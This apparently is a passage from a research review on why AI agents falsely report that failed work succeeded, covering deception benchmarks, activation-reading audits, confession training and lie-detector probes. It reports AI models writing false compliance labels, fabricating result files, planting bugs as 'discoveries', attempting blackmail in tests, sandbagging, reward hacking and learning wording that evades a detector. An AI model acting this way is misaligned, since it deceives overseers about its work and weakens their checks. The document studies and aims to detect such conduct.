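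They calculate two scores. The *deceptive behavior score* is the chance that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, which they take to mean that it knew about the gap. The *deceptive intention score* measures a consistent lean towards one answer:

ρ = log [P("yes" | complete chain) / P("no" | broken chain)]

The score is zero if the model does equally well on both kinds of problem and positive if it tends to fill in missing links. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes". Across 16 models, both scores tended to rise with the length of the chain, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. They acknowledge that neither score alone establishes deception, since the first could reflect a lack of ability and the second a systematic error, but they regard high values on both as strong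 evidence of it.

Ordinary error can produce high values on both scores. A model might look for a gap and answer "yes" when it doesn't find one. If it finds 95% of gaps in short chains and 60% in long ones, and always answers correctly when the chain is complete, its intention score is log(1/0.95), or 0.05, for short chains and log(1/0.6), or 0.51, for long ones. If it also finds the gap in 99% of the easier follow-up questions for short chains and 95% of those for long chains, its behavior score rises from about 0.05 to 0.38. Both scores rise with chain length, although the model never says anything it believes to be false.

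Wu and colleagues also gave two models a kind of incentive by flattering them and telling them that the user strongly suspected a path existed. The intention score moved towards "yes", but the behavior score, which is meant to detect statements the model knows to be false, hardly changed. They conclude that the behavior score depends mainly on the length of the problem, which one would also expect if the score measured mistakes.

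The same objection applies to questioning the invoice agent. If someone asked, "Is an invoice from 20 March to 10 April correct?", the agent might work through the dates and answer no. It might have known this when it wrote "Everything works", or it might have worked it out only when asked.

### Which studies varied the incentive

To test whether an agent responds to incentives, an experiment must change the agent's benefit from a false report, or its chance of being caught, while keeping the task, the evidence and the permitted answers the same. Most of the studies above didn't do this. Guo and colleagues varied the format, the instructions and the tools, while Smyth and colleagues deliberately applied no pressure. Zhu and colleagues applied different kinds of pressure but used different tasks for each.

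Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, come much closer. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, materials and tools. One version of each pair is neutral and the other adds an inducement of one of four types:

- *Pressure*, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement.
- *Incentive*, such as a better ranking.
- *Opportunity*, such as a system that accepts the agent's own status report without checking it.
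- *Conflict*, such as a department that wants to keep its original conclusion.

Another language model judged whether each run misrepresented what the agent had been told, and it agreed with human judgments in 97% of a sample of 100. Averaged over nine models, the rates of misleading runs were:

| Type of task | Neutral | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
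| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects with progress reports | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Every model became more misleading on every type of task. On long projects, Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 1.5% to 48%, and Claude Opus 5 from 58% to 83%. A fixed habit of claiming success can't explain increases this large. Missing information can't explain them either, because both versions of a task give the agent the same facts.

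However, these rates combine all four inducements. A department that insists on keeping its conclusion gives the agent something close to an order, so an agent that complies may be obeying rather than calculating. The opportunity condition is the most informative about deliberate misreporting because it changes the chance of discovery without asking for a particular answer. The rates also count only misleading runs, so they don't show whether the inducements made agents more enthusiastic about work that had succeeded.

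Results on discovery are also ambiguous because a warning about review may work partly by reminding the model of what people want. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model impossible coding tasks, on which it sometimes cheated by writing code that recognized the tests. Cheating fell when the prompt included a sentence saying that a person would review the work or that the session was being recorded. It also fell when the added sentence told the model not to special-case tests and didn't mention monitoring. When asked about the remaining cheats, the model named the special case every time, so it wasn't determined to hide them.

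Written reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence of whether an agent knew its claim was false. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to choose between honesty, keeping a secret and completing a task. They sent 30 false claims, and in 21 cases their reasoning had already acknowledged that the claim was false. This is closer to a lie than anything in the benchmarks above, though the agents were protecting a secret rather than hiding a failure. In 18 of 20 such cases examined more closely, the agent argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and in 12 of those 18 it ended up treating the claim as true, much like self-deception in people. With an added instruction, agents sent almost as many false claims (28) but acknowledged only 12 of them as false. Reasoning that contains no admission is therefore weak evidence that a false report was an honest mistake.

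### Separating a motive from a habit

The honesty instructions in these studies reduced false reports, but this result is consistent with more than one explanation. An agent that misreports deliberately might stop because the user has made clear that honesty matters. If the cause is trained suppression, the instruction might counteract a habit of sounding confident. If the log records the failure, a field labeled "evidence" might simply make the model consult a line it would otherwise have given little weight, like the outweighed signals in Section 4.

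Researchers could separate the first two explanations by varying the consequences when they ask for honesty. They would start with failed runs in which copies of the agent, asked neutrally, consistently say that the repair has probably failed. They would then ask the original agent for an honest report each time. In half the cases they would tell it that hidden tests will check the report, and in the other half that nobody will check and that success earns a bonus. If training has only suppressed doubt, the request should work about equally well in both halves. If the agent reports success to get the bonus, the request should work mainly when the agent has been told about the tests.

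It would be more revealing to give the agent the bonus for reporting failure, perhaps by granting it more computing time when a repair fails. An agent that misreports for gain should then sometimes claim that a working repair has failed, which a trained habit of reassuring users would give it no reason to do. Reversing the incentive also helps because training may have taught the agent to sound confident whenever a prompt mentions scores or deadlines, in which case it would respond to a bonus for reporting success without weighing the reward.

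An agent could also misreport to please the user rather than to earn a bonus. A request for honesty would remove that motive, so the agent would look like one with a trained habit. To distinguish the two, researchers could leave out the request and ask for two reports, one to the user and one to an automatic log that no person will see. An agent that wants to please should be more candid in the log, while a habit should affect both reports.

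These tests work only if the agent believes what the researchers tell it. An agent that suspects it is being tested may expect hidden checks in every condition and report honestly in all of them.

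## Audits that look for a representation of misleading

Behavioral tests can't always reveal an agent's motive. Developers who can record its activations can also look for a state that represents the act of misleading someone.

A representation of misleading differs from a failure signal. Suppose the invoice agent's activations encode "invoices that span two months are still wrong" just before it writes "Everything works". This representation of failure is compatible with deliberate misreporting, trained suppression and missing access. If the activations encode "this wording will keep the user from noticing", the agent represents the effect of its message on the user. Only this second representation is direct evidence of deliberate misreporting, because trained suppression doesn't require it.

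Deliberate misreporting requires an agent to represent both that its work failed and that it is trying to make the work look successful. An agent that tries to make its work look successful and believes that it is successful is only presenting it well. The representation of misleading must also concern the agent's own message, because a model processing a crime novel will encode a lot about deception without deceiving anyone.

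### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a way to search for such states without deciding in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Training makes this quantity small:

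loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The researchers reward the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover h, and they train the reconstructor to recover it more accurately. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

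The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. The descriptions therefore read like accounts of thoughts partly because the first training examples were written that way.

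### A false compliance label

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic audited transcripts from its training. In one, the model had to complete a task without using macros (short programs that automate steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions did. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes phrases from these descriptions, such as "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers" and "possibly to cheat detection".

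These phrases mention an audience, a false impression and a purpose, so they are closer to a representation of misleading than anything else in the audits described here. The Decoder concludes that the model was deliberately trying to deceive a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the descriptions suggest this, and they report no causal test on this transcript.

The verbalizer could also have added the motive itself. The activations might have encoded just the rule, the macro and the false label, which would be enough to make anyone suspect a trick. The verbalizer is a full language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it could infer things that aren't in the activation. As with the failure probe in Section 3, the conclusion might exist only in the researchers' tool. They could check this by showing the model the same code and attributing it to another programmer. If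 the NLA produced the same phrases, they would describe how the code looks to a reader rather than the writer's intent.

The researchers did run a causal test in a simpler setting, with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description at one token, then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one. Steering along the difference between the two activations made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering along a random direction did. They see this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice.

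Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The result was also fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behavior and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of Opus. In any case, the experiment didn't test false reporting, because the user could see that the number was even.

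### A silently corrected calculator

In another audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user would wrongly assume that the answer came from the tool.

According to the NLA descriptions, the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but was not planning to deceive.

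They checked the first part of this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much a model's features contribute to its output. A feature for "ends in 91", active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from but doesn't test the claim that there was no plan. That claim rests on when the references to deception appeared, and the NLA reads only one layer, so it could have missed an earlier plan.

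Words about concealment can also come from the prompt. In this transcript, the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they use the Jacobian lens to list the words a model is disposed to say. In that case, "hiding" was active before the tool returned its wrong result, when the model had nothing to hide. They attribute this early activity to the prompt's description of tool calls as private.

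### How an NLA can invent content

NLA descriptions contain many false details. The Decoder reports that their claims were correct about 64% of the time for general topics but only 24% for specific quotes or numbers. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements.

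All these checks compare claims about the input with the actual text, but researchers have no such text for checking claims about what the model intended. More training may not make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior.

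Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, and that a description can do this while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an NLA writes "hiding a known failure" whenever an agent closes a task after running few tests. The reconstructor can learn which activations go with that phrase and rebuild them well, even if no agent ever hid anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

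A better test uses a model whose hidden motive researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this. According to The Decoder, AI agents investigating this model found the underlying cause in 12% of runs when they had an NLA but no training data, and almost never with other tools. So NLA descriptions can reveal a hidden motive, though not reliably. But the researchers had built the NLA from the altered model, which had learned about those flaws from its training documents, so some of the successful descriptions may have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

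In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested something closer to a false success report. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it reliably invented the missing information without saying so. An NLA then described activations from the invented passage, and another language model judged whether the descriptions indicated fabrication. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged transcripts without fabrication only about 1% of the time.

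This is evidence that the model sometimes represents information it made up as made up. But the results varied so much between training runs of the NLA that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare different versions of the method. The activations also came from the passage where the model was already writing the false information. Representing a record as made up is closer to representing failure than to planning to make someone believe the record.

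### The fabricated results file

Gurnee and colleagues found two suggestive words when they used the Jacobian lens to audit Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead of improving the system. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, the lens showed "realistic". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, says that this word "likely" reflects an intent to make the fake data look plausible.

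That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others:

- *Manipulation* is an ordinary word for changing data. It could also express a correct judgment that the edit was improper, which would be awareness of wrongdoing without a plan to hide it.
- *Realistic* could describe a constraint on the numbers. Programmers often want sample data to be realistic without meaning to fool anyone.
- The model may have been considering whether the *situation* was realistic. In a staged blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt.
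- The model might have been ready to admit the manipulation later, if someone had asked what it had done.

The edit itself is stronger evidence of misconduct than either word. To find out how much evidence the words add, researchers could ask the same model to fill a similar file with openly labeled sample data. If "realistic" were just as active in that task, its activity during the original edit would be weak evidence of deception.

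In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was active when it changed course, and "fake" was active when it wrote that it would add the bug, before it had used any word related to deception. This timing is more consistent with a plan than the timing in the calculator case. But "fake" is also an accurate description of the bug, and doesn't refer to anyone who might believe the bug is real.

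Deception words can appear when a model has nothing to cheat on. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. They may reflect a general disposition, but they can't show that a particular reply is deceptive.

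### A direction associated with cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes a related signal, a direction in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire found the direction by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The company reports that probes for this direction generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

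To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This is evidence that the direction represents something like cheating, but it also shows that the direction responds to cheating by others. Reward hacking also need not involve a false report, since an agent could exploit a faulty test and openly say so.

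### Low belief with strong commitment

Researchers can also ask models about their misleading answers directly. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be true (b, for belief) and how firmly they could defend it (c, for commitment). The gap between the two is

Γ = c − b

If the invoice agent rated its report at 0.3 for truth and 0.8 for commitment, the gap Γ would be 0.5. Another language model read each answer with its reasoning and flagged the answers it judged to be attempts to mislead. When nobody had asked for a false answer, the average Γ for Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash was positive for flagged answers (0.03 to 0.31) and negative for the rest. Low belief alone separated flagged answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88.

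The flagged answers were mostly false and most of the others were true, so this AUROC partly measures how well the models recognize wrong answers. Commitment also differs from intent, since a debater can know that an argument is easy to defend without wanting to deceive anyone with it.

The method also failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their belief in their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. Asad and colleagues observe that these models behave as if they believe what their training taught them, but stress that the ratings are reports, not verified beliefs.

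One of their results bears directly on the NLA cases. When asked about its deceptive answers afterwards, Qwen recognized at least 88% of them as deceptive, both before and after fine-tuning that favored unethical choices. Probes could detect this recognition in its activations, but the researchers found no evidence that it was active while Qwen was writing the answers. A model may therefore be able to recognize an answer as deceptive later without having represented it as deceptive while writing it.

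### From accompaniment to cause

A representation of misleading could accompany a false report without causing it. The model might form the representation by reading what it has just written, or the prompt might produce both the representation and the report. Anthropic compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers have to intervene on the representation to rule this out, as in Section 4.

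Gurnee and colleagues did this for a different state, the model's recognition that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. So recognizing the test had helped keep it from attempting blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues report no such experiment for the results file.

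For the invoice agent, researchers could remove the suspected representation of misleading just before the final message, after both failed and successful repairs. If that representation caused the false reports, the agent should admit more failures without becoming more doubtful about repairs that worked. Removing a random direction of the same size should not have this effect. The researchers should also check that the failure signal is still there. If the removal erased that signal too, the agent might keep reporting success because it no longer represented the failure.

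*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a design that could help isolate such a direction. It compares passages where a model cheats with passages from the same run where it declines to, so the task stays the same, and then steers the model along the difference.

Reading activations can't replace such experiments. It doesn't show whether the agent would have written something else if the user had been about to check, because that situation didn't occur. Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Bazzani and Mossing, found that NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behavior.

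An audit that finds no representation of misleading doesn't show that the agent had none, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and the median coding run in Section 1 has about 36,000, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe. The descriptions can also omit something the model writes openly. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA descriptions of neighboring tokens showed no sign of this.

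## What each reading implies for honesty training

Developers usually have to choose a training method before anyone has established why an agent reports success after failed repairs. The reason still matters, because a reward that cures one problem can leave another untouched or make it worse:

| Reading | Remedy | What can go wrong if another reading is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting | Change the incentives so that false reports no longer pay | An agent that makes honest errors can't escape the penalty by being honest, so it adds warnings to everything |
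| Trained suppression | Reward doubt that matches the results | An agent that misreports for gain becomes accurate where graders score its reports and carries on elsewhere |
| Missing access | Train a new link from the signal to the report, or give the user an external check | If the probe detects only task difficulty, the agent learns to report difficulty |
| Probe artefact | Measure again before training anything | If the signal was real, the developers throw away a useful warning |

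Suppose the developers treat every false "Everything works" as a lie. They give 1 point for a true success report, deduct 3 for a false one and give nothing for a report that warns the user. Suppose also that the invoice agent, which succeeds in 30% of its repairs, has no information about which ones. Claiming success then earns −1.8 points on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3), so the agent learns to attach a warning to every report, even when the repair worked. False success reports fall to zero and the developers may think they have stopped the agent from lying, but the user still doesn't know which repairs to check.

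Punishing only knowing falsehoods seems fairer, but it could reward an agent for not checking its work. If the penalty applies only when a probe finds a strong failure signal, the agent could avoid the penalty by running fewer tests, because it would then have less evidence of failure and a weaker signal.

If the signal may be an artefact, developers should compare attempts at the same task, as in Section 3, and decide beforehand by what margin a probe must outperform a classifier that reads only the text. Subhnil and colleagues set such a margin. Their probe was reliably better than their text classifier on both models, but by less than the margin. A gain that small is a weak basis for retraining a model on the probe's scores.

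### Paying for calibrated doubt

On the trained suppression reading, the agent needs a reward for justified doubt but not for doubt in general. A *proper scoring rule* provides one. It scores a stated probability so that the agent gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually has. The *Brier score*, for example, charges

cost = (s − y)²

where s is the stated chance that the repair works, and y is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. For a repair with a 30% chance of success, the costs are:

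| Stated chance | Cost if the repair works | Cost if it fails | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Overconfidence costs three times as much as accuracy here, and excessive doubt costs more than accuracy too. In general, if the true chance is q, the average cost is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q(1 − q) + (s − q)²

The agent's report can't change q(1 − q), and the squared difference is zero only when s equals q.

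The Brier score also rewards the agent for using information about the particular run. Suppose that half of its repairs have a 50% chance of working and the other half have a 10% chance. If the agent can't tell them apart, it does best by always stating 30%, for an average penalty of 0.21. If it can, it does best by stating 50% for the first half and 10% for the second, which lowers the average penalty to 0.17 (0.25 on the first half and 0.09 on the second). Training could therefore strengthen a weak link between the failure signal and the report, though the gain of 0.04 is small.

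The score is only as reliable as the check behind it. The incomplete tests in Section 6 accepted every working repair and half of the broken ones, or 65% overall. With that grader, the agent would minimize its expected penalty by stating 65%, because the rule trains it to predict the grader's verdict. Adding a reward for sounding confident also distorts the report. If graders give a bonus of k × s on top of the Brier score, the agent's best report is q + k/2. With k at 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of success would report 55%.

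Developers who also want good repairs have to combine the Brier score with a reward for them. Sarfati and colleagues describe two attempts to do this. Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals can conflict during training, so they train the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

A simpler approach is to show the model examples with suitable confidence attached. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B after publishing the method and the criteria for success. Before training, the model stated near-maximal confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and used the number of right answers to set a target confidence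 for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. As planned, he then trained the model only on questions whose most common answer was right.

The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed 893 questions, mostly ones that the model always got wrong, so almost every remaining example had a target near 95%, and the model had almost no examples from which to learn when to be less confident.

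Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, an unplanned run that he reports as exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a copy trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501. The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so its ratings helped separate right answers from wrong ones but were still badly calibrated. Its accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. Since the drop was the same with and without wrong answers in the training data, the wrong answers probably didn't cause it.

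Because the targets described questions rather than individual answers, the model mainly learned which questions it tends to get right. An invoice agent trained this way could warn users about hard repairs, but it would not necessarily warn them more often after a failed attempt than after a successful one at the same repair.

### Confessions

The bonus k shows why it helps to score honesty separately. If one reward covers both the work and the report, an agent can gain by being less honest to make a better impression. OpenAI's *confessions* remove this trade-off. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request as usual. Then, in response to a separate message, it lists the objectives its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties. Another model scores this confession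 for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers used this step in 25% of the training.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They argue that admitting a fault is the easiest way to satisfy the judge, even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more whenever the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should usually be possible, because a model that cheated can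 show how, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

They tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure.

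In the example that Barak and colleagues give, the model noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact. It then labeled its sentences with exact numbers, which was at least reckless, and admitted the failure when asked. An agent determined to deceive could have defended the numbers, so the model seems to have written the false labels for the task reward and to have had no reason to repeat them once a different reward applied.

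eWeek reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it didn't confess depends on how often it misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess 22% of its violations if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, but about 7% if it broke them in 60%. In some of the tests for cheating, it confessed to nearly 90% of violations.

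Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to leave a failure out of its confession when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. A model that still wanted to hide its misconduct should show the opposite pattern, because it can hide only what it knows about. Either the separate reward removed the model's motive to hide misconduct, or the model had little motive to begin with.

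The same pattern limits what confessions can reveal about the invoice agent's work. The agent can confess that it never tested an invoice spanning two months if it has that information, and the judge can check the log. But if the process behind the report has no access to the failure signal, the agent can't report the failure, and the argument that honesty is the easiest option doesn't apply. A confession that lists no problems is therefore better evidence that the agent isn't hiding a known failure than that the repair works.

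After training, the model was also less likely to write in its confessions that it was unsure whether the bad behavior had occurred, and more likely to name the behavior and the objective it had violated. That could mean it had become more candid, or only that it was examining its answers more thoroughly. Barak and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may answer honestly about the problems people ask about and never mention one that nobody thought of.

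A confessing model can still draw on its activations from the original task, including information it never put into words. Barak and colleagues ask whether this makes its confessions more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's, but they leave the question open. Section 5 proposes a similar comparison. Greater accuracy on its own transcripts would be evidence against the reading that the model lacks access to its internal state.

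### Tests on models that lie

Shortly before OpenAI presented confessions, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported two small results in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They asked models to find false statements in transcripts of their own answers. Telling a model that the answers came from another instance of itself didn't help. Models also did worse when asked about an answer in the same conversation, where they could draw on their original activations, than when the transcript was quoted in a new prompt. This gives no sign that access to those activations helps, but the model may also have been more inclined to defend an answer it had just given.

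The main purpose of their work was to compare methods of making models honest. They used five settings:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to intend harm.
- A model solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- A model follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it.
- A model hides its goal of exploiting flaws in reward models. This is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from Section 8.
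- Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers MASK questions under pressure to lie.

None of the methods could use labeled examples from these settings. The best training method used prompts that encouraged deception, paired with honest responses. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as ordinary code, did clearly worse, so the gain didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. The model with the hidden goal still answered honestly only 36% of the time after honesty training, and 10% with honesty prompts alone.

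Simply asking a model whether a transcript contained falsehoods detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking the honesty-trained version gave 0.88. Steering the model towards honesty before asking gave only 0.54. Probes for truth also generalized poorly. Other researchers had trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and obtained an AUROC of 0.96 on a Llama model. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this on Claude Haiku 3.5. Similar settings gave 0.70, and a different way of reading the activations raised this to 0.82. They abandoned probes after further poor results, though they don't think this makes probes useless for auditing.

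These results can't show which reading was correct, because Wang and colleagues define a lie as any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it is aware of this at the time. By this definition, a model that generally knows the capital of France but names Toronto in a moment of confusion has lied. They chose this definition because it covers the false statements that someone could in principle detect with the model's help alone. Detecting such statements is a sensible goal for a monitoring tool, but the definition puts concealment, suppressed doubt and momentary confusion in the same category.

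In the password setting, Wang and colleagues continued the conversations past the model's wrong solutions to see whether it recognized them as wrong. The model conceded that the solution was wrong in 77% of these continuations, but it also conceded this for 40% of its correct solutions. If a developer counted only the admissions after wrong solutions, a model that always admitted to being wrong would get a perfect score.

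Another approach is to train honesty separately from the rest of the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't change how the main model does its task, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues tried to create a separate honest persona without an adapter, but this worked no better than ordinary honesty training. The persona sometimes lied about the same things as the assistant, and teaching it honesty also made the assistant more honest.

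### Training on probe readings

If a failure signal exists but the report doesn't use it, developers can leave the model unchanged and use a probe as an external check. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) takes this approach for computations that start from corrupted input. A probe could detect the corruption in the middle of the computation, but the layers that produced the answer didn't seem to use this information. The researchers therefore had the model generate several continuations and used the probe to pick one. Miao and Ungar instead feed a probe's estimate back into the model to steer its stated confidence (Section 4). Both methods need access to the activations whenever the model runs.

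Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead used a probe to edit the training data. They had Qwen3-14B reason about trivia questions, answer them and state its confidence, while a linear probe made a separate confidence estimate from the activations just before each answer. They then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. For example, when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, the model answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the edited response kept York as the answer and lowered the confidence to 66.

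The calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on new questions from the same dataset, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other datasets. The same training with the original numbers brought little improvement, so the gain came from the probe's estimates. These estimates also worked better than labels based on how often the model got each question right, even though those labels estimated its accuracy better. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode but can only memorize what they don't. If they are right, the training did create a link between an internal signal and the report.

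But the probe's signal was mostly about the question. Among answers to the same question, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. When Xi and colleagues labeled every answer to a question with the probe's average for that question, the calibration error on other datasets fell slightly further, to 0.099. A coding agent trained this way might learn to say that repairs like this one often fail, which would at least be better than saying that everything works.

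Critics of training on internal signals worry that the model will learn to evade the probe instead of telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a version of this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe as a lie detector. In their 65,000 examples, a user asks about something in the model's instructions, such as an incident the company would prefer to hide. The model gets 2 points for a lie the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches. This scoring imitates graders who like pleasant lies until someone exposes them.

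If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies at random earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average. That exceeds the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. Yet models trained with GRPO, the method described in Section 6, lied in more than 85% of their responses when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. To make lying pay at that rate of detection, they must have learned which lies the detector would miss. With more accurate detectors, the same method produced honest models. Direct preference optimization (Section 5) gives a model little chance to discover what escapes detection, because its pairs of responses are fixed in advance, and it kept lying below 25% for realistic detectors. A stronger penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model also helped.

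Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the activations of the original model as it processed the response, not those of the model in training. The trained models therefore evaded it through their wording. When the penalty for drifting was very weak, one used a fixed template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find text that evades a fixed detector, but it doesn't show a model moving a signal inside its own activations to where a probe can't read it. That remains a reasonable worry, since the scores of Bottman and Oblomkov's probe shifted during reinforcement learning even though nobody had trained against it.

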